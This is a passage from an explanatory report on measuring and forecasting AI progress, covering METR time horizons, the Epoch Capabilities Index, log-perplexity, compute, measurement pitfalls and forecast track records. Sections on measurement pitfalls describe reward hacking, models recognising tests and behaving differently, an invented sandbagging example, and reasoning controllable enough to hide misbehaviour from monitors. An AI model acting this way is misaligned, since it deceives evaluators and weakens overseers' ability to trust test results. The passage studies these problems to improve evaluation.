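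Longer tasks keep the scale useful as AI improves, but timing people on them requires many hours of human work. The human attempts used in the 2025 paper took 2,529 hours in total. Timing three people on one 160-hour task would take 480 hours, almost a fifth of that total.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses scores from existing benchmarks and doesn't require timing how long people take to complete tasks. It deals with the problem that each benchmark is informative only for a while. Early models all score near zero on hard tests, and later models all score near 100% on easy ones, so few tests can compare models released several years apart.

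Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this with a method similar to item response theory, the statistics behind many standardised school tests. Examiners use it to estimate the ability of the candidates and the difficulty of the questions together, from the same set of answers. Ho and colleagues treated AI models as the candidates and whole benchmarks as the questions:

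score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that describes how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Suppose three models have taken two tests, but only Model B has taken both:

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | no score |
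| Model B | 88% | 27% |
| Model C | no score | 73% |

Models A and C have no test in common, but they can be compared through Model B, which took both tests. If the easy test's difficulty is set at 0 and both slopes are assumed to be 1, Model A's score of 50% on that test puts its capability at 0 too. Model B scored 88% on the easy test, so its capability is 2, because σ(2) is 0.88. It scored 27% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is 3, one unit above Model B's capability, because σ(−1) is 0.27. Model C scored 73% on the hard test, so its capability is one unit above the test's difficulty, at 4. Model C is therefore four units ahead of Model A. The formula also predicts the missing scores, about 5% for Model A on the hard test and about 98% for Model C on the easy one.

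The answer depends heavily on Model B, the only link between the two tests. It also depends on the slopes, which the example had to assume because four scores are too few to determine them. If the hard test had a slope of 2, the same scores would put its difficulty at 2.5 and Model C at 3, so Model C's lead over Model A would shrink from four units to three.

Real data has many more links. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with scores on fewer than four benchmarks. About four-fifths of the possible scores were still missing. A fitting program adjusted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones.

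The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. On Epoch AI's public index, which uses larger numbers, Gemini 3 Pro scores about 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4.

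A score of 2.65 means little by itself, so Ho and colleagues compared their scores with METR's results. They found that a model with score *C* has a time horizon of roughly e^(3.69*C* − 4.58) minutes. For GPT-5 this is about three hours, between METR's old estimate of 138 minutes and its new one of 214. The two measures agree quite well, though both rely heavily on tasks that a computer can mark.

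A single overall score cannot capture everything about a model. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall scores predicted. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted, while Gemini models did better. Estimates of the newest benchmarks' difficulty are also uncertain, and probably too high, because few models have scored well on them yet.

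The paper's error bars have a narrower meaning than METR's. To calculate them, Ho and colleagues moved one model's estimated capability up or down until the fit to the data became 5% worse. The error bars therefore show how tightly the existing scores constrain the estimate, but not how much it would change with a new set of benchmarks.

### The trend in the index

Ho and colleagues found that the best models had been improving by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), so a year's progress was about equal to the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. By their conversion formula, a year's progress multiplied the time horizon by about 7.6, doubling it roughly every four months. The yearly rate is an average over several years, and later analysis by Epoch AI found the speedup in 2024 described earlier.

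Analysts have to decide which models to include before they can check whether AI progress has sped up. Epoch AI usually counts only models that beat every earlier one when they came out. It has also tried using only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and two ways of converting the data into a daily series. One of the conversions corrects for release frequency, because more frequent releases can look like faster progress even if the underlying pace is the same. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of trend to the data, starting with a straight line, and its main conclusions held however it selected the data.

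The index could also provide early warning that AI progress is speeding up. In tests on simulated data, Epoch AI could reliably detect a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months. The simulated speedup was sudden, however, and a gradual one might be harder to detect.

### Anthropic's internal version

Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code to make its own index, the AECI. According to the online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic introduced it in its safety evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview. The AECI uses the same statistical method as Epoch AI's index but different data, covering about 300 models, most of them from Epoch AI's public collection, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own.

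AECI scores are not directly comparable with ECI scores because each scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit. Few scores connect Anthropic's private benchmarks with the public ones, so the link between the two sets is as fragile as the one Model B provided in the example. Comparing the ratio by which progress has sped up on each scale is somewhat safer, because changing the units does not affect a ratio, though changing the benchmarks still can.

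The advantage of the AECI is that Anthropic can include unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the index had been growing about 1.7 times as fast as before, and that adding newer internal models raised this to about 1.9. He acknowledges that, with public models alone, someone could argue that progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise continued at its old rate. In its own assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, METR estimated that progress was roughly twice as fast as before, with a wide interval of about 1.3 to 3 times.

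### Log-perplexity

Log-perplexity involves no tasks at all. It measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step a model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

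*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

*N* is the number of tokens in the text, and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the correct token at position *i*, given all the tokens before it. A lower *L* is better, and a perfect predictor would score 0. Researchers also call *L* the cross-entropy loss. Perplexity is e^*L*.

If a model always gives the right token a probability of 0.5, then *L* is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, and the perplexity is 2. This is the same uncertainty as in a choice between two equally likely options.

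Real models assign high probabilities to some tokens and low probabilities to others. Suppose a model gives the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Their negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, which average 1.03, for a perplexity of about 2.8. The third token contributes about three-quarters of the total, because the measure heavily penalises a model for giving the correct token a low probability.

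OpenAI has tracked log-perplexity for years. On its internal codebase, log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 for a recent model. This means the geometric mean of the probability assigned to the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. Small differences in log-perplexity can accompany large differences in ability, as they do here between the original ChatGPT and a model that solves open problems in mathematics. Log-perplexity alone does not indicate what the new abilities will be.

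Loss is hard to interpret partly because nobody knows how low it can go. Some text is inherently unpredictable, such as the name a programmer chooses for a new variable. A fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of the avoidable error if the lowest possible loss were 0.60, but only a fifth if it were 0.30. OpenAI expects apparent progress to slow as models approach that minimum, with each small gain corresponding to a larger increase in intelligence.

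Log-perplexity also misses improvements made after pretraining. OpenAI notes that teaching a model to reason step by step greatly increases what it can do without lowering its loss.

Comparing companies is difficult too, because they test on different text and train on different mixtures of data. Even if they test on the same text, they may divide it into tokens differently. If two models predict a passage equally well overall, but one company's tokens are twice as long, that company's loss per token will be twice as high. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters or bytes fixes this problem, but the companies would still have to agree on a text that none of their models had trained on.

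### Computing power and efficiency

Inputs can be easier to track than abilities, because a large training run needs a great deal of hardware. For a standard language model that uses all its parameters (its weights) on every token, a common rule of thumb for the number of arithmetic operations is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text would therefore take about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

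An analyst who doesn't know the size of the model can estimate training compute from the hardware instead, by multiplying the number of chips by their maximum speed, the share of that speed achieved in practice, and the length of the run. For example, 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 70 days, also perform about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. The developer knows all these numbers, but outsiders often have to infer them from chip purchases, data centres and hints in company announcements, and an error in any of them changes the result by the same proportion.

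Raw compute leaves out gains in algorithmic efficiency, the reductions in compute that come from better training methods and data. Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold every year. It used leading models' capability scores and training compute to estimate statistically how much of their improvement came from more compute and how much from better software.

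With this method, an error in estimating compute leads to an error in estimating software progress. For example, if analysts overestimate how much compute went into new models, they will credit too little of the gain to better methods. Epoch AI's figure is near the low end of Barnett's range of threefold to sixtyfold per year.

Effective compute combines the two inputs. It is the amount of compute that a developer using the methods of some earlier year would have needed to get the same result:

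effective compute = actual compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since the base year

Suppose a company's largest training run uses five times as much compute as its largest run a year earlier. Effective compute has grown 30-fold if efficiency improved sixfold, but 15-fold if it improved threefold and 300-fold if it improved sixtyfold. After a second year at these rates, the highest estimate would be 400 times the lowest. Effective compute is a sensible idea, but uncertainty about efficiency can currently outweigh what analysts know about the hardware.

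The formula also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in every training run. Some methods may help large runs much more than small ones, so a company that tests them only on small models could underestimate their value at full scale.

| Measure | What it covers | What it leaves out | Who can compute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | The length of software, machine-learning and security tasks that a model can complete | Most other kinds of work, and tasks longer than those in the suite | METR, or anyone with its tasks, the human timings and access to the model |
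| ECI | Overall performance on many benchmarks, on a scale that covers several years | Strengths and weaknesses in particular fields, and abilities that no benchmark tests | Anyone, since the code is public and the method can use published scores |
| AECI | Overall performance on mostly private benchmarks, including that of unreleased Anthropic models | The same as the ECI, and any direct comparison with public ECI scores | Anthropic |
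| Log-perplexity | How well a model predicts unseen text | Gains from step-by-step reasoning, and performance on any particular task | The developer, or an outsider with the test text and the model's token probabilities |
| Training compute | The number of operations used to train a model | Better methods, and computing done after training | The developer exactly, and outsiders approximately |
| Effective compute | Training compute and better methods together | Differences in how much a method helps at different scales | The developer approximately, and outsiders very roughly |

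## When do the measurements mislead?

Even if testers compute every measure in that table correctly, the results can mislead people about how capable AI is or how fast it is improving. They can make progress look slower or faster than it is.

### When models outgrow a test

When an ordinary benchmark saturates, scores bunch together near a ceiling. Lee puts the ceiling for MMLU at about 93%, because around 6.5% of its questions contain errors. Leading models have been close to that ceiling since 2024, so someone who relied on MMLU would think progress had almost stopped.

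METR's time horizon has no upper limit, but the estimates become very uncertain once a model can do most of the longest tasks. In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR described this as "at the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks", according to The Decoder.

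Suppose the curve has a slope of 0.6, as in the earlier example, and that the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in METR's suite all take 16 hours. A model with a 32-hour horizon should complete about 20 of them, and a model with a 64-hour horizon about 24. A difference of four tasks, which could easily be luck, would therefore double the estimate. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14 and a half hours to eight or 20. Choices in the analysis matter more as well. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, while earlier models' changed less. (The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 is from after the correction.)

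The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, as METR did in November. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete is doubling every 3.6 months. Adding longer tasks will therefore probably help METR for only a limited time, and Kinniment and colleagues conclude that capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can take a month off work to attempt one.

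A commenter on the forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* suggested cheaper methods, such as having AI models judge how hard tasks are, or using observational data. Many of these would not produce a figure in human hours, so METR might be able to tell that AI was making researchers ten times as productive, but not whether the AI's time horizon was over 200 hours.

### Does "twice as fast" mean anything?

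Saying that AI progress has doubled in speed requires assuming that each point on a capability scale represents the same amount of ability. Critics of these scales argue that benchmark scores are ordinal, meaning that they only rank models. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness is also ordinal. It ranks each mineral above those it can scratch, with topaz at 8, corundum at 9 and diamond at 10. But in laboratory measurements, the step from corundum to diamond is several times larger than the step from topaz to corundum.

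Suppose three models released a year apart score 1, 2 and 4. The yearly gain doubled from one point to two, so progress appears to have sped up. But if we replace each score with its base-2 logarithm, the scores become 0, 1 and 2, and progress appears steady. The models are in the same order either way, so if the order is all we can learn from the tests, we can't tell whether progress sped up.

The same data can show very different amounts of progress depending on the scale. By Lee's figures, the best time horizon rose from three hours in August 2025 to 12 hours in February 2026. That nine-hour gain was three times as large as all previous progress combined, but it amounted to only two doublings, compared with more than 12 between GPT-2 and GPT-5. Under Ho and colleagues' conversion formula, the ECI behaves like the logarithm of the time horizon, so exponential growth in hours appears as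 a straight line on the index.

Ho and colleagues assumed an S-shaped curve for every benchmark, and a different curve would change the distances between models on the ECI. With their curve, on a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 73% counts as one unit of capability, and so does a rise from 73% to 88%. Benchmark makers also design new tests to distinguish between the models available at the time. Many new tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning appeared at around the same time as reasoning models, so the speedup in 2024 might partly reflect a change in the tests.

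Ho and colleagues could answer that people can check their assumption about the curve's shape. If someone stretched one part of the capability scale, curves of the same shape would no longer fit every benchmark, so a good fit across many benchmarks is some evidence that the spacing is meaningful. They could also cite the speedup in METR's data, but this is weaker support than it seems, because Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's scale has its own uneven stretch between two and 30 minutes.

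"Twice as fast" is still useful shorthand for comparing progress with the past. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic made "roughly two years of historical progress over the last year". This means its models gained about as many points in one year as they would have in two at the earlier rate, not that they became twice as intelligent.

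Many safety decisions require only the order in which models rank. Applying a capability threshold requires knowing only whether a model is above or below it, and the date a model first passes a given test is the same on every scale. The best remedy for the scale problem is therefore to forecast when models will pass particular tests and to treat claims about the overall speed of progress as rough summaries.

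### Tidy tasks and messy work

A test is valid if it measures what people use it to measure. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. Witkin cites METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones: a computer can score all of METR's tasks, none involve other agents, and few involve scarce resources or penalties for mistakes.

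METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and reports that their performance also drops substantially when METR judges the work as a whole instead of using an automatic check. METR's *Notes* describe a test of this on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of problems from open-source software. The maintainers who review proposed changes to such software would have rejected roughly half of the changes by recent AI agents that passed the benchmark's automatic tests. If a model scored 80% on the benchmark, only about 40% of its changes might be good enough to use.

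OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete real research tasks at an AI company on their own, grouped by how long the tasks would take a person. The last two rows of this table are rough calculations from those estimates, made by drawing the kind of curve METR uses through each month's two success rates and treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
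|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, a similar pace to that on METR's benchmark, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reached a similar result from OpenAI's more detailed data. Naam puts OpenAI's 80% horizon at about 16 minutes, with slow growth since June, and Google's at nine minutes. Naam calculates that estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google.

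Part of this gap comes from how people measure task length. METR times people who are new to the task, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume experts of that kind, a 33-fold gap shrinks to about threefold. That is still a large error for a manager deciding how much work to give an agent without checking it. METR's benchmark seems reasonable for tracking how fast the 50% horizon is growing, but poor for estimating how much real work a model can do reliably.

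Any single figure also hides large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them, and 25% in writing code to run finished models. METR (2026) found that time horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. A model with a 12-hour horizon on software might have a horizon of only 7 to 18 minutes on such work.

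The best remedy is to test models on real work and have people judge the results. Hong (2026) did this in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, using tasks from Epoch AI's staff. Such tests are slow and depend on the judges' opinions, so they are more useful for occasionally checking a benchmark than for replacing it.

### Training for the test

A test is contaminated when its questions and answers get into a model's training data. The model may then remember the answers instead of working them out. Suppose a model can solve half the questions on a test by itself and has memorised the answers to a fifth of the rest. It will score 60%, and someone who sees only the score can't tell that ten of those points came from memory.

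Testers can protect a test by keeping some of it secret. *Humanity's Last Exam* held back a private set of questions to check for this problem. When METR tests an open model on its private tasks, it looks for a hosting company that will not retain the data.

Keeping a test's questions secret doesn't stop developers from targeting the kind of task it contains. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. A common version of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. At first, a high score on a coding test indicates programming skill, because being good at programming is the main way to get a high score. Once companies compete for the score, they may find easier ways to raise it, such as training on problems very similar to those in the test.

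METR's chart has become this kind of target. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have fought to outdo each other's time horizons. In 2025 the leading models' horizons were between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks, with publicly known topics. A company could have raised its score by training on similar topics, without any intention of gaming the chart. A larger and more varied suite makes this harder. (Companies could also game a limit based on log-perplexity, which a later section discusses.)

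Models can also exploit a test through reward hacking, which means satisfying the scoring program without doing the task. METR uses software and language models to flag suspicious attempts, which several people then check. Checks like these are part of why a full evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks.

### Tools, prompts and effort

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. Testers write instructions, give the model tools such as a web browser or a program for running code, and decide how much computing it may use on each task. If they do this badly, a capable model gets a low score. Even a fair test gives only a lower bound on ability, because someone else may find conditions in which the model can do a task it failed.

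A model's average success rate can greatly understate what an attacker could do with it, because the attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once. If a model solves a problem in 20% of its attempts, ten independent attempts will produce at least one correct answer 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and if a computer can check the answers, the attacker can pick out the correct one.

METR found a case in which a little extra training revealed much more ability. It tested whether four reasoning models could follow instructions about how to write out their reasoning. Developers read that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and a model that can control it might be able to hide them. At first the models followed the instructions 2.9% of the time on average. After a small amount of training on similar instructions, they followed them 8.8% of the time on tasks unlike those in the training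 data.

Company staff may also use models much more intensively than testers do. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. A test with a small budget would be a poor measure of what a model can do for the heaviest users. One remedy is to report how performance changes with spending instead of a single score. For dangerous abilities, evaluators can also give models extra training before testing them, since a determined attacker might do the same.

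### Models that recognise tests

The lower-bound argument matters more if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In a METR note from November 2026, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor studied 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like bait for misbehaviour.

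Alignment tests are the most prone to mislead, because a model that behaves well when it detects a test may behave differently in ordinary use. A good result could mean that the model is safe or only that it recognised the test. Transformer, a news site that covers AI, reports that in its written reasoning, GPT-6 Astra mentioned much more often than its predecessor that it was being evaluated. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access to the model, concluded that its tests had lost much of their value.

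Capability tests can understate a model's ability if the model deliberately does worse than it could, which is known as sandbagging. A model might sandbag only on certain kinds of work. In an invented example, testers give a model matched coding tasks, describing half as safety research and half as capabilities research. The model completes 30% of the tasks described as safety research and 45% of the others, without disclosing that it is holding back.

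Because the tasks are matched, a gap between the two scores that is too large to be chance must come from how the model responds to the description. Someone who saw only the scores might instead conclude that safety research was harder for AI to do. A company that used such scores to compare the automation of safety and capabilities research, as Chan and colleagues recommend, would misjudge why safety was behind.

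Testing the same task under different descriptions is a good way to find this problem. Building tests from real work gives models fewer clues that they are being tested.

### Unreleased models

Public measurements usually cover only the models that companies have released. METR's investigation of Anthropic, published in early November 2026, included three internal models that finished training between July and October. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes them as better than any model the public had seen. Mowshowitz points out that the acceleration at Anthropic is clear only when these models are included.

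A delay in releasing models affects the apparent level of AI more than its apparent speed. If capabilities double every four months and the public sees each model four months late, the best internal model is always one doubling ahead, but the public trend has the right slope. The slope becomes wrong if the delay changes. If the delay grows from two months to five over a year, the public sees nine months of progress in twelve, and the trend looks 25% slower than it is. If the company later releases its backlog, progress will seem to jump.

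Outside testing also adds delay. METR warns against treating its chart as a complete record of the most capable models, and at one point in 2026 the chart had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Access to internal models is the best remedy, but it helps the public only if evaluators can publish what they find. Anthropic, for example, redacted much of the evidence that METR considered most convincing.

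### Too slow or too fast?

Saturated benchmarks, weak elicitation, sandbagging and unreleased models make AI look less capable than it is. Contamination, training for the test and tidy tasks make it look more capable. Uneven scales and wide confidence intervals around recent time-horizon estimates can mislead in either direction. An error of constant size affects the measured level of capability but not the trend, so errors distort the measured pace mostly when they grow or shrink over time, as when the delay before release lengthens.

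If measurements make progress look slower than it is, people start building safeguards too late. In the earlier example with invented costs, failing to prepare for a dangerous ability cost ten times as much as preparing for it unnecessarily. People testing for dangerous abilities therefore have reason to worry more about underestimates than overestimates, and to set the highest score that counts as safe some margin below the dangerous level.

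Overestimates can lead to unnecessary restrictions and make later warnings less believable. They can also be dangerous if people rely on AI for safety. A company might let its model design the tests for its successor because of the model's coding scores, but METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful. According to Newsroom America, models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which, like designing evaluations, has no automatic check.

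The errors don't cancel out, because they affect different kinds of work. Tests that use tidy tasks exaggerate AI's ability most where success is hard to judge, as in choosing a research direction. They exaggerate it less in finding software flaws, because a program can check whether an attack on a flaw works, although breaking into a defended network is messier. For anyone tracking AI's hacking ability, unrealistic tasks are therefore a smaller concern than unreleased models and tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability.

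## How well has AI progress been forecast?

Forecasts of AI progress contain the errors in the measurements they are based on, and they add assumptions about the future. Forecasts of benchmark scores a year ahead have sometimes been close, but since 2025 most forecasters have underestimated progress. Forecasts of more distant milestones have no track record yet. The most discussed of these milestones is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people, though definitions vary a lot.

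### Methods and what they assume

The simplest forecasting method is to extend a trend, as in the earlier calculation of when models would complete week-long tasks. It requires no theory of what causes progress, but it assumes that the causes will keep working at the same rate. A breakthrough or a chip shortage would make the forecast wrong, possibly without warning in the past data.

Compute-based models are meant to account for the causes of AI progress. The best known is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, which estimated how much computing a human brain does and projected when developers could train an AI on a comparable scale. Its median estimate was around 2050. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, that estimates of the brain's computing vary by several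 factors of ten. If training compute keeps growing four- to sixfold a year, each factor of ten in the estimate moves the projected date by 15 to 20 months, and by much more if growth slows.

Some newer forecasting models rely on measurements of AI systems instead. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an "Automated Coder" would need. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather give up its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

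Expert surveys rely on the ability of people who work on AI to foresee where it is going, and their answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, but the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. The time companies need to adopt the technology may explain some of this 69-year gap, but is unlikely to explain all of it. The 2047 estimate had also been 2060 in a survey a year earlier.

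Other methods rely on general forecasting skill. Superforecasters are people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, and platforms such as Metaculus combine the predictions of many forecasters. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. Skill at such short-range questions may not carry over to forecasting AGI. In prediction markets, a bet on a distant event also ties up the bettor's money for decades.

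Scenarios, which are detailed stories about one possible future, help people think about how developments might affect each other. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes AI systems automating AI research and then advancing very rapidly. Kokotajlo had also written a scenario in 2021, which he looked back on in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. A long story is less likely to come true in full than any single part of it, so checking its pace and main events makes more sense than asking whether all of it came true.

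Sarma and colleagues found that hardly anyone had tried to reproduce the influential models or test them under different assumptions. They also cite an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI timelines, in which the experts' dates looked no different from those of non-experts or from those in predictions that had already failed. Language models drafted most of the review, and the researchers checked and revised it.

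### Early surveys and tournaments

Forecasts from the earliest large survey held up quite well. In 2016, Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers about 32 AI milestones. About six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the answers with events and judged that, overall, the experts had neither overestimated nor underestimated the pace of progress.

Forecasts were worse in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit. According to Hadshar, it brought together 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half experts, for four months of forecasting and debate, and rewarded them for persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy. One question was whether AI would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025),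 but AI systems did it in July 2025.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* provides a broader test. It scores a survey in which 421 people forecast, about a year ahead, the state of AI at the end of 2025.

| Question | Value at the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
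| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Share of Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

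The benchmark forecasts were good, particularly for FrontierMath, where scores rose twentyfold. Forecasts of events outside the benchmarks were worse. The median forecaster gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" in 2025, and it did. Many had doubted that models could give much help to people with only basic training. The low estimate may be the survey's most worrying error for safety planning, because a "high" rating was the kind of threshold that calls for stronger safeguards.

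These forecasters were unusual. Most came through a newsletter and social media posts about AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Those who expected this by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later, which suggests that the group did not do well on benchmarks simply because it expected fast progress in general.

### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

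In October 2026, Todd, a writer on AI, scored forecasts from a wider range of people in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Many of the forecasts came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025 and Todd joined that August. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year project that repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public.

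| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
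| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

Most people's FrontierMath forecasts were lower than Todd's, so their errors were even larger. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off overall. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18. Todd thinks *AI 2027* is among the most accurate forecasts, since events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace it described.

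The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported a median estimate of 60% that AI would solve one, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. A quarter of the panel's experts gave about 81% or more, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

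There are some reasons not to take Todd's tally at face value. Several of the forecasts were for the end of 2026, and Todd scored them in October. A forecast that is too low can fail early, as soon as events pass it, but one that is too high can't fail until the deadline. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 looks too high, but it was still open. The misses are also related. If mathematics and coding both improved quickly because of the same change in training methods, then several wrong forecasts amount to one mistake repeated. And OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and answers, as Sarma and colleagues note, which makes the company's own scores harder to interpret. (This doesn't explain the open problems, which had no known answers to leak.)

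Forecasters were right about some slower-moving changes. Most, including Todd, expected that AI would not have a large effect on economic output or employment by now, and it hasn't.

### Why were so many forecasts too low?

Todd gives two main reasons for the mistakes in the early forecasts. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, so Todd often picked a number about halfway between the slow trend and the fast one, but the fast trend continued. Todd also treated percentage points as equal steps, although on a new benchmark a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

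FrontierMath shows how much the second mistake can matter. The best score rose from 2% to 40.7% over roughly the course of 2025. If it had kept gaining percentage points at the same rate, it would have reached 70% by the end of September 2026. Fitting the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues use for benchmarks to the same two scores gives 91%, close to the 94% that models reached.

But the starting point also matters. OpenAI's o3 model raised the top score to 24% around the time of the 2025 survey. If the calculation starts from 24% instead of 2%, the S-shaped curve gives only 55% for September 2026. Someone could have chosen the right kind of curve, used real data and still made a forecast that was far too low. With so few data points, extrapolation requires considerable judgement about which results belong to the trend.

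### How long does a change of pace take to show?

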